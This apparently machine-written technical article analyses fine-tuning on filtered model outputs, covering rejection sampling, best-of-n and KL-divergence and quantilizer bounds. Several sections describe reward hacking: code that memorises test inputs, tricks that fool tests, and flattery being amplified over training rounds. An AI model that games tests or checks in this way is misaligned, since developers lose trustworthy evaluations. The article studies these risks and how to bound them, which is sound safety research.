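# Fine-tuning language models on weakly filtered outputs: capability gains, drift and reward hacking

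## What fine-tuning on filtered outputs is, and why weak filtering matters

Fine-tuning on filtered outputs trains a language model on examples that have passed a test of their result. A language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces text by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's parameters to make a set of finished outputs more probable. The filter determines which outputs are in that set. For example, developers might include a maths solution only if its final answer is right, or a program only if it passes its unit tests.

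Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on those of its own outputs that pass a filter. For one maths problem, a developer might sample eight answers from the model, with enough randomness that they differ, and check each final answer against the key. If three are right, the developer discards the other five and trains the model on those three, including their working, as if a tutor had written them. The developer repeats this over thousands of problems. The share of outputs that pass is the acceptance rate, written $p$, which is 3/8 in this example. The distribution that the eight answers were sampled from, before filtering, is the base distribution.

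*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) includes a training stage that works almost exactly this way. The task is to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The researchers sampled eight reasoning traces for each training reaction from a model they had already fine-tuned, kept the traces that ended in the correct product, and trained on those. Their 27-billion-parameter model was already right on 85.8% of its samples, so a naive filter would mostly have retrained it on reactions it could already solve. How much the same check filters out therefore depends on how often the model is already right.

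*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines the procedure formally. In simplified notation, draw $K$ candidate solutions to a problem $x$ from a sampling model, number them $y_1$ to $y_K$, and keep the correct ones as the training set $D(x)$:

$$D(x)=\{\,y_k : \mathrm{corr}(y_k)=1\,\}$$

The function $\mathrm{corr}$ depends only on the final answer, so $D(x)$ includes a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel, and excludes a careful solution with a slip in its last line. A rule like this, which keeps or drops an output based only on its result, is an outcome filter.

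### How the methods differ

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the loop into steps: developers choose prompts and a scoring method, generate completions, select the best, and fine-tune on them with the ordinary supervised loss. Without the selection step, this is plain imitation. Developers make four choices in this loop that matter for what follows.

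The outputs used for fine-tuning can come from people, from the model in training, or from another model. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, distinguishes training a weak model on a strong model's correct solutions from training a model repeatedly on data it has produced itself. The base distribution is that of whatever produced the outputs, so "staying close to the base distribution" means staying close to the strong model's distribution in the first case and to the model's own in the second.

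Another choice is between pass/fail and ranking. A pass/fail filter may keep all of the outputs for a problem or none. Problems that the model never solves drop out of the training set, which then leans towards easy ones. Ranking always keeps something, even when every answer is bad. The result also depends on whether completions are ranked within each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Keeping the top completion for each prompt covers all five prompts, but keeping the top five overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth.

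Developers must also decide how many rounds of training to run. After one round, the improved model can generate the samples for the next, a process called expert iteration. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains the appeal of repeating this process with best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A model trained to imitate the selected outputs is only as good as best-of-n applied to the original model, so further gains require another round.

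When fine-tuning runs for several rounds, each round can start from the latest model or from the original. *CUA-Master* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, restarts every round from the same base checkpoint and trains on a growing pool of verified runs, to avoid "potential optimization drift". Restarting removes degradation that has built up in the parameters, but it does not undo the effects of earlier filtering, because the newer data still come from models trained on filtered outputs.

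The best-known methods combine these choices in different ways. STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) samples one attempt per problem from the model itself, keeps it if the final answer is right, and repeats this for many rounds, retraining from the original model each time. According to *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), ReST also uses the model's own samples over repeated rounds, but alternates between sampling from the current model and improving that model on the samples; a variant called ReST-EM uses a pass/fail filter. Best-of-n distillation ranks a model's own samples and trains the model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have selected, in one round or several. With filtered human data, people write the outputs and the developer keeps the successful ones. This normally stops after one round because the outputs don't come from the model being trained.

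STaR fits the scheme badly in one step, where a model that fails a problem receives the correct answer as a hint and tries again. If the new derivation ends in that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint. With the answer in its prompt, the model may write a derivation it would almost never have written otherwise, so this step brings in outputs from outside the original base distribution.

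### A routine step in training

Developers of large models now routinely filter the outputs they use for fine-tuning. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the DeepSeek team took a model partway through its training, sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 examples. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs. When no fixed rule could check an answer, another language model compared it with the reference answer.

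Similar steps appear throughout the technical reports of 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) used rejection sampling to build training data for logical reasoning and to improve its data for coding and agents. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes using the step between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers sampled outputs from the model that the earlier stage had produced, filtered them for correct answers and other criteria, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on those that passed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes filtering another developer's model outputs. The team had Kimi K2.6 answer questions about videos by writing and running code, and kept the 14,169 runs that finished normally, executed their required tools and matched the reference answer. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and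 colleagues, 2026) calls rejection sampling "a standard method" for agents that repair software, where the filter is whether the submitted patch passes the tests.

Some developers also rank outputs. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND, a best-of-n distillation method, among the components of the model's reinforcement-learning phase. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) team, however, used all of their generated runs in the main phase of supervised fine-tuning, with no correctness filter.

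Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the "most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field, and notes that nobody has published a canonical implementation or an explanation of why it works so well. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how selective a developer's filter is.

### Why imitation looks comparatively safe

The argument for imitation is that a good copy does harmful things about as rarely as its source. Suppose support staff disclose a customer's password once in a million conversations. A model trained on their conversations that accurately reproduces the distribution will also disclose one about once in a million, even if nobody anticipated the disclosure or wrote a rule against it. A system that searches for the highest-scoring action lacks this protection, because it may find an action that no member of staff ever took.

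Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a version of this. If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, there is an upper bound on its probability under their imitator. At each step, the imitator considers the models of the demonstrator that still have substantial weight given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the imitator hands the decision back to the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Ordinary fine-tuning neither takes this minimum nor hands decisions back, so the theorem is better evidence that the intuition is coherent than that any particular language model is safe.

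Even the informal version of the argument requires that the source rarely does harm and that the copy is accurate in the rare cases, where there is little data. There is also no particular reason to expect a model that only copies to become better than its source, which is why developers add a filter.

### A filter is also an optimizer

The trouble is that selecting by result is already a form of reinforcement learning, that is, of training a model to increase a reward. Zelikman and colleagues show this for STaR. Give the model a reward of 1 when its answer $\hat{y}$ equals the correct answer $y$ and 0 otherwise, and write $\hat{r}$ for the reasoning that came before the answer. The direction in parameter space that increases the expected reward fastest is then

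$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_M(\hat{y}_i,\hat{r}_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=y_i)$ is zero for wrong answers, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. For right answers it is one, which leaves the ordinary supervised gradient. The developer who throws away five answers and trains on three is therefore taking a step of reward maximization. Zelikman and colleagues call STaR an approximation to this because it uses the model's single most probable attempt (built up token by token) instead of a random sample and makes several updates on the same batch. *Is it RL or Data?* cites a related argument that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, reduces under the usual modelling assumptions to a filtered, iterative form of supervised fine-tuning.

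If one of the three correct answers among the eight was reached through two errors that cancelled out, filtering still raises its share from an eighth of the samples to a third of the training data. Each of the two sound solutions gets the same increase.

Weak filtering can also make a model more likely to cheat. Suppose a model writes some sound code, which passes the unit tests half the time, and some code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored outputs, which passes every time. Keeping only the programs that pass doubles the odds of the trick relative to sound code, whatever their initial shares. If sound code keeps failing half the time on each round's new problems, and the model reproduces its training data faithfully, five rounds multiply those odds by 32. Nobody chose to teach the trick, which may have been very rare in the base distribution and would have stayed that rare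 with fine-tuning on unfiltered outputs.

Training on lightly filtered outputs probably changes a model less than reinforcement learning in general, because in a single round a filter can only reweight outputs that people or models already produce. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that dropping failures instead of training against them encourages the model to stay closer to the distribution that supplied the samples, which limits how far it can progress before new samples are needed. But expert iteration draws new samples every round. *Agent Q* (2024), describing the family of methods that includes STaR and ReST, observes that the objective penalizes divergence only implicitly, through the limit on the number of training rounds. If the developer keeps adding rounds, nothing in the objective limits the divergence.

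So whether the argument from imitation still holds for filtered data depends largely on how strong the selection is and what else tends to pass the filter.

### What to look for, and what counts as mild

Three outcomes are worth keeping apart, because the same training run can produce any mixture of them.

Capability gain is improvement at the task itself, on problems that were not in the training set. A model may learn to reliably solve problems it used to solve one time in eight, or to solve problems it previously failed no matter how many samples it drew. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples solves a problem, helps distinguish these two kinds of gain.

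Distribution drift is change in the model's outputs beyond what the filter selects for. After training on correct maths answers, a model might solve every problem in the same way, or get worse at translation. *GLM-5* reports a similar problem in sequential reinforcement learning, where optimizing for one objective after another can lead to "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities. The team added a final training stage to recover the lost skills.

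The proxy reward is the score that the filter uses, and the true reward is the quality that the score is meant to represent. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the proxy by means that would score poorly on the true reward. A wrong output that passes the filter is a false positive. A few false positives may only add noise, but hacking begins when the model learns what they have in common and produces more of it. Developers already look for hacking. The *K2-Horizon* team audited their model's passing runs on a test of command-line tasks to check that it had done the tasks and had not gamed the evaluation.

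Selection strength is usually measured by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. Selection counts as mild here if it moves the distribution by about 2 nats or less per round. Best-of-16 or weaker selection meets this limit, as does a pass/fail filter that accepts at least one output in seven. The eight-answer example, which accepts 3/8 of outputs, comes to roughly one nat. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt. If the developer keeps only the best completion, the lower end of that range is mild, but best-of-30 is slightly over the limit at about 2.4 nats. The limit applies to each round separately, so many mild rounds may still move the model far from where it started.

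## How strongly a filter selects: acceptance rates, best-of-n and KL divergence

A developer who knows a filter's acceptance rate, or how many samples it ranks, can work out how strongly it selects without reading a single output. Take one prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ in the base distribution and $q(y)$ its probability after selection. The density ratio $q(y)/\pi_0(y)$ is how many times likelier the output has become, and KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs:

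$$D(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured here with the natural logarithm, so at one nat a typical selected output is about 2.7 times as likely as it was before filtering, and at two nats about 7.4 times. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has been applied to a score.

### Pass/fail filters

A pass/fail filter removes the outputs that fail and leaves the relative odds of the others alone. The passing outputs had a total probability of $p$, so dividing each of their probabilities by $p$ makes them sum to one again. Every surviving output therefore has the same density ratio, $1/p$, and the average of its logarithm is

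$$D(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{1}{p}$$

This is exact. For the filter that accepts three answers in eight, it gives 0.98 nats.

Sampling until an output passes gives the same distribution as filtering. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the KL divergence from the number of tries. If the first success comes on try $M$, the estimate is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1}$, which is 0 for a success on the first try and 2.08 for one on the fifth. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many repeats converges on $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Calculating $\log(1/p)$ from a measured pass rate works less well with few samples, because the result is infinite whenever none of them passes.

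### Best-of-n

For best-of-n, suppose first that no two outputs share a score and that no single output has a noticeable probability. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of base samples that score below it. The ranks of base samples are then spread evenly. The best of $n$ samples ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density $nu^{n-1}$, and because the base density is 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio. Under best-of-8 the very best outputs become eight times likelier, while an output of median quality becomes 16 times rarer. The KL is

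$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

since the second integral equals $-1/n$. When outputs share scores or have substantial probabilities the KL is lower, so the values below are maximums. The last column gives the pass/fail filter that would move the distribution equally far.

| n | KL of best-of-n, at most (nats) | Acceptance rate with the same KL |
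|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 25% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4% |

Doubling $n$ never adds more than 0.69 nats of KL divergence, so the number of samples needed rises quickly as the target divergence grows. OpenAI estimated that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per prompt.

A filter that accepts 30% of outputs and best-of-8 have about the same KL divergence but select differently. The 30% filter makes each accepted output 3.3 times as likely and eliminates the rest. Best-of-8 makes the top outputs up to eight times as likely and leaves mediocre ones a small chance. According to Beirami and colleagues' formulas, an output chosen by best-of-8 beats a fresh base sample up to 89% of the time, compared with 85% for the 30% filter if it keeps the top-scoring outputs. For a rare harmful output, the largest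 density ratio matters more than the average, so best-of-8 is riskier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

### Why the formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound

For several years researchers, including OpenAI's, quoted $\log n-(n-1)/n$ as the exact KL of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The better output can at most double in probability, so the KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 nats at $n=64$.

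The derivation above fails here because an output with a substantial probability occupies a whole interval of ranks. In the formula, the density ratio rises across that interval, but the whole interval is one output, and its actual ratio is the average over the interval. Averaging the ratio cannot raise the KL, because $x\log x$ is convex. Summing over the intervals proves that the formula is an upper bound on the KL for every prompt and every $n$.

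For long outputs, the bound is usually very close. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With best-of-16 and $\delta$ of one in 100,000, that is less than 0.005 nats. For prompts with short answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 samples in their tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. If the top-scoring output has base probability $\varepsilon$, the overestimate grows roughly as $\log(n\varepsilon)$ once $n$ is well above $1/\varepsilon$.

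Coarse scores loosen the bound even when every answer is long and unique. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a maths problem are correct, the score is 1 or 0, and the developer runs best-of-8 and breaks ties at random. The correct solutions together correspond to the better output in the two-output example. The KL divergence is 0.67 nats, compared with the bound of 1.20 in the table.

To get closer to the true value, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the base probability $\varepsilon$ of the output that won:

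$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The estimate treats the winner as a single block of probability at the top of the ranking and everything below it as continuous. When $n\varepsilon$ is tiny, it reduces to the old formula. When $n\varepsilon$ is large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is the KL of a pass/fail filter that accepts only the winner. The estimate never exceeds the old formula, and it followed the exact KL closely in the paper's numerical examples, though single estimates can vary a lot. Tens of thousands of random trials are consistent with the paper's conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true KL, but the paper does not prove it.

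The estimator assumes that each output has its own score, so it misses how loose the formula becomes when outputs tie. Any one long correct solution has a tiny probability, even when half of all samples are correct. Theorists have since adopted the corrected reading. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites the formula as an inequality.

### Selecting more gently with soft best-of-n

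The number of samples is a crude control, since nothing lies between $n=1$ and $n=2$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a finer one. The developer draws $n$ outputs as before, but then picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores $r$:

$$\Pr(\text{keep } y_i)=\frac{e^{\beta r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta r(y_j)}}$$

At $\beta=0$ every candidate is equally likely, so the result is the base distribution. As $\beta$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If $\beta$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the result approaches a "tilted" distribution proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{\beta r(y)}$, which has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the base. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For scores between 0 and 1, this divergence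 is at most $\sinh^2(\beta/2)/n$, or 0.17 nats when $\beta=2$ and $n=8$.

How far soft selection moves from the base took longer to pin down. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved the bound

$$D\le\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

With eight samples and $\beta=1$, the bound is 0.81 nats. It rises towards $\beta$ as $n$ grows but never exceeds it, so a developer who sets $\beta$ to 2 stays within the mild range however many samples they draw. For large $\beta$, the bound approaches $\log n$, which is looser than the existing bound for ordinary best-of-n.

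Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, explain that the bound from Aminian and colleagues can be so loose because it depends only on the range of the scores, not on how common high-scoring outputs already are. They prove that soft best-of-n with any finite $n$ is never further from the base than the tilted distribution is. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 4, the tilted distribution is 0.48 nats from the base. Soft best-of-8 therefore moves at most 0.48 nats, while the bound from Aminian and colleagues allows 1.96.

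Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound that a developer can estimate from scores alone. The developer computes the selection probabilities for each pool of $n$ candidates, subtracts their entropy from $\log n$, and averages the results over many pools. The result for a pool is zero when the probabilities are equal and nearly $\log n$ when one candidate dominates. The average exceeds the tilted distribution's KL by less than $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. An excess that large would matter on a scale where 2 nats counts as mild, but their numerical search suggests that the worst case is nearer 0.15 nats. In a toy model with eight outcomes, the estimate stayed close to the exact value whether high-scoring outputs were common or rare.

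Soft selection also gives lower scores on average than always choosing the highest-scoring output. That can be worthwhile when the score is unreliable. Aminian and colleagues found that soft selection reduced the damage from a weak reward model.

### Why an average acceptance rate misleads

These results apply to one prompt at a time, and acceptance rates vary greatly between prompts. Filtering produces a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, on a problem that the model solves once in 100 tries, but only 0.11 nats on one that it solves nine times in ten.

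Suppose a developer has equal numbers of these two kinds of problem, samples each problem equally often, and keeps every correct solution. The overall acceptance rate is 45.5%, which corresponds to 0.79 nats and looks comfortably mild. But the easy problems supply 90 correct solutions for every one from the hard problems, so hard problems fall from half of the prompts to about 1% of the training examples. Write $\bar p$ for the overall acceptance rate and $p(x)$ for the rate on prompt $x$. The total then splits exactly into two parts:

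$$\log\frac1{\bar p}=D(\text{kept prompts}\,\|\,\text{original prompts})+\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\Big[\log\frac1{p(x)}\Big]$$

Here about four-fifths of the 0.79 nats comes from the change in which problems appear, and the rest from the change in how the model solves them. In the extreme case, a model always solves some problems and never solves the others, so the filter removes the unsolved problems and leaves the solutions to the rest unchanged. A model with an overall pass rate of 86% could fit this case, or it could have a pass rate of 86% on every problem.

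*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a severe shift of this kind in a widely used dataset of maths solutions, whose makers had sampled solutions from GPT-3.5 and filtered them by final answer. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but after filtering, 51.1% of those problems had no solution left and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a similar case in a recommendation system. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt and kept at most one, which stopped easy prompts from supplying extra examples. Even so, only 1,940 of the 6,000 prompts produced a response that passed, and the other two-thirds dropped out of the training set.

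The usual remedy is to draw more samples for hard prompts. Tong and colleagues kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions or, in another version, up to 192 for the hardest, with a cap on the number of attempts. This is often feasible, since their 7-billion-parameter model found at least one correct answer to 90% of test problems within roughly 100 samples. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar scheme that gives successively harder problems 2, 10 and 100 attempts.

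Rebalancing makes the selection stronger, though. If the developer in the example keeps equal numbers of solutions to easy and hard problems, the average KL within problems rises from 0.15 nats to 2.36, which is above the limit for mild selection. Half of the training set now consists of solutions to hard problems, where the filter accepts only one sample in a hundred. Flukes and tricks may well make up a larger share of these solutions than of the accepted solutions to easy problems.

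Best-of-n keeps one output for every prompt, so it doesn't change the mix of prompts, and the values in the table apply to each prompt separately.

### How repeated rounds add up

Suppose each round of expert iteration trains the model to copy the selected distribution exactly, and the prompts and score stay fixed. With a continuous score, the best of five outputs that were each the best of five is the best of 25. More generally, *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) notes that $t$ rounds of best-of-$n$ equal one round of best-of-$n^t$. The paper tested this on a summarization task. Models distilled from a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped improving, while repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising the score. The repeated rounds followed nearly the same curve of score against KL divergence as the single rounds with larger $n$.

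Over several rounds of best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting distribution can exceed the sum of the divergences for each round. Each round of best-of-5 moves the distribution 0.81 nats from the previous round's. Three rounds sum to 2.4 nats, but the divergence from the starting distribution is 3.84 nats, because every round favours the same outputs as the earlier ones.

With a pass/fail score, if the developer keeps every output that passes and the model learns their distribution exactly, all of its outputs pass in the next round and further filtering changes nothing. Its KL divergence from the base model stays at $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the base model's pass rate. *Faster WIND* (2024) shows that under repeated best-of-n, the top-scoring outputs keep the relative odds they had in the base distribution.

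Best-of-n with a pass/fail score approaches the same limit more gradually. If a behaviour appears in 5% of outputs and always gets the higher score, best-of-5 selects an output without it only when all five candidates lack it. The share of selected outputs with the behaviour is therefore $1-0.95^5$ after one round, $1-0.95^{25}$ after two and $1-0.95^{125}$ after three.

| Rounds of best-of-5 | KL from the start, continuous score (nats) | KL from the start, pass/fail score (nats) | Share of outputs with the favoured behaviour |
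|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 23% |
| 2 | 2.26 | 1.59 | 72% |
| 3 | 3.84 | 2.98 | 99.8% |

The limit for the pass/fail score is $\log 20$, or 3.00 nats, so the distribution has almost stopped moving after three rounds. If the behaviour is flattery, or a trick that fools the tests, this is still a problem because nearly every output has it by then. The first round moved the distribution by only 0.18 nats, far below the limit for mild selection.

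The movement also stops only if a given output always passes or always fails the filter. That isn't the case when each round brings new tests that correct code may fail.

### The trained model has to be measured separately

These figures all describe the filtered distribution used for training. The trained model can end up closer to its starting point than that distribution is, or much further away.

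Undershooting is common, because training often stops before the model matches its target. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, deliberately limited one stage to 10 steps, and the student did not fully fit the teacher. The training loss matters too. Ordinary supervised training on the winners of best-of-n minimizes the KL from the target to the model, which mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to outputs the target contains. In best-of-8 experiments, Sessa and colleagues found that models trained on this loss alone reached lower score ranks than models whose loss also penalized outputs the target makes unlikely.

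Overshooting can be far larger. The target's KL is calculated as if the supply of selected outputs were unlimited, but a real training set contains only a few for each prompt, and a model can memorize them. Suppose three of eight solutions pass, and each of the three had a base probability of $e^{-100}$, which is ordinary for a text of a few hundred tokens. The target is 0.98 nats from the base, but a model trained until it produces only those three solutions is about 99 nats away. Training may also change how the model answers prompts outside the filtered set, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure that change.

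Even runs with the same scoring rule can end at different KL divergences from the original model. Sessa and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model by repeated best-of-2 distillation, changing only how they updated the reference model that supplied the samples. They replaced it every 50 steps in one run and kept it as a moving average of the trained model in the other. The score rose equally in both, but the moving-average run ended with a significantly lower KL.

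A developer can measure the trained model's KL divergence directly by sampling outputs from it and averaging the difference between each output's log-probability under the new model and under the original. The original model is the right comparison only when it also supplied the training outputs. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs may end up far from its own starting point even with no filter. For human demonstrations, the acceptance rate still gives the KL of the target exactly, because the derivation never uses the probability of an individual output. But a developer can't measure the trained model's distance from the human distribution by comparing log-probabilities, because nobody can compute the probability that a person would have written a particular text.

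## What the safety argument for imitation still guarantees after filtering

Suppose support staff disclose a password once in a million conversations. A model that imitates them accurately is about as safe as they are. If the developer trains the model only on conversations that customers rated five stars, the disclosure rate may go up, since a customer who has forgotten a password may be delighted to hear it. But if one conversation in five earns five stars, the rate among those conversations can't exceed five in a million, whatever customers like.

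Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this for a design called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the result. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its designer trusts, such as the actions people would take in the same position. It ranks those actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Taylor proposed it as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, which may be a bizarre one whose score is too high. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, so at most 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth.

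### The proof, and why it covers ordinary filters

Let $c(y)\ge 0$ be the harm that output $y$ does. The quantilizer drops everything below its cut-off and divides the remaining probabilities by $q$, so no output's probability $Q(y)$ exceeds $\pi_0(y)/q$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even for a score that an adversary designed. If $c$ is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, the expected harm is the probability of a harmful output.

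A pass/fail filter multiplies the probability of every accepted output by $1/p$, so the same proof gives a factor of $1/p$. For best-of-n the factor is $n$. The method can only return an output that it has drawn, and the chance that at least one of $n$ draws produces $y$ is at most $n\pi_0(y)$. The exact formula from Beirami and colleagues leads to the same place. Write $F$ for the probability that a base sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ for the probability that it scores strictly lower. When no two outputs share a score, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

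$$F^n-(F^-)^n=\pi_0(y)\big(F^{n-1}+F^{n-2}F^-+\dots+(F^-)^{n-1}\big)\le n\,\pi_0(y)$$

because $F-F^-=\pi_0(y)$ and none of the $n$ terms in the bracket exceeds 1.

The argument from draws is more useful because it covers any rule that picks one of $n$ samples, including soft best-of-n and combinations of filters. For example, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies selection by a learned reward among outputs that a learned safety check accepts. It defines safety hacking as returning an unsafe output that the check wrongly accepted. However poor the check is, the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most $n$ times the chance that a single sample is unsafe.

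Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the factor $n$ to bound errors in the score. They measure error by how often the score and the true reward disagree about which of two base samples is better. If the score and the reward disagree on 2% of these pairs, they disagree on at most 20% of comparisons between a best-of-10 output and a base sample. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why errors increase with more samples, which is that the score is accurate on typical outputs but a large $n$ selects unusual ones.

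Sriraman and Block's remedy is effectively a quantilizer. It draws $N$ outputs and returns a random one from the best $1/M$ of them, which keeps the factor at $M$ regardless of $N$. For example, picking at random from the top 10 of 100 samples has a factor of 10, compared with 100 for best-of-100.

### Density-ratio limits and KL limits

Suppose a model produces some harmful output once in 10,000 samples. Best-of-10 sampling can make any output at most 10 times as likely, so the harmful output appears at most 0.1% of the time, even if it always gets the highest score.

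Now suppose a developer knows only that a model has moved 1.40 nats from the base, which is the most that best-of-10 can move it. If harmful outputs had probability $\varepsilon$ in the base and have probability $h$ now, the KL divergence must be at least

$$h\log\frac{h}{\varepsilon}+(1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, this reaches 1.40 nats when $h$ is about 21%. So the KL figure alone allows a harm rate about 200 times the highest rate best-of-10 can produce.

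| Base rate of harm | Most that best-of-10 allows | Most that a KL limit of 1.40 nats allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 13% |

Each time the harm becomes a hundred times rarer, the middle column falls a hundredfold, while the last column falls only from 45% to 21% and then to 13%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a model can make a rare output far more likely while the divergence stays small. For example, a model that raises the probability of an output from one in a million to one in a hundred has multiplied it 10,000-fold, but if the rest of its behaviour is unchanged, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats.

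A density-ratio limit of $R$ implies a KL limit of $\log R$, but the reverse does not hold. A larger KL divergence also doesn't always mean a higher worst-case risk. Picking from the top tenth moves the distribution 2.30 nats and best-of-10 moves it at most 1.40, but both have a worst-case factor of 10. Picking from the top tenth also scores better, beating a fresh base sample 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. This follows from another of Taylor's results, that a quantilizer gets the highest average score possible for a given limit on the density ratio.

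The 2-nat threshold for mild selection therefore describes a filter fairly well but is a poor safety standard for a trained model. If the 2 nats came from accepting one output in seven, no harmful output became more than seven times as likely, but other kinds of training with the same 2 nats could have changed the probability of rare outputs by almost any factor.

### What the bound takes for granted

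A factor of seven is reassuring only if the base rate of harm is low. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, points out that nobody can write down a trusted distribution. The natural substitute is a model trained on human text, which might occasionally imitate a deceptive AI. The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little, because whatever makes the system more capable also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replies that quantilizers should be compared with systems that optimize outright, and that an unsafe base is a bigger worry than the statistical increase in risk from filtering. The commenter seems to be right about mild selection, since seven times a negligible rate is still negligible, and a base that does harm once in 50 outputs is unacceptable even without filtering.

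The bound also requires the sampled outputs to come from the base model in question, so it doesn't cover STaR's hinted derivations. It has to be calculated using the acceptance rate for each prompt. On a hard problem where one output in a hundred passes, the filter can make a trick up to a hundred times more likely.

The proof also calculates total harm by adding up the harm from each output, but some harms depend on how many outputs act the same way. If 1% of trading programs sell on a given day, the market absorbs it, but if a filter raises the share to 10%, they may together cause a crash. If harm grows with the square of the share, a density ratio of 10 can raise it a hundredfold.

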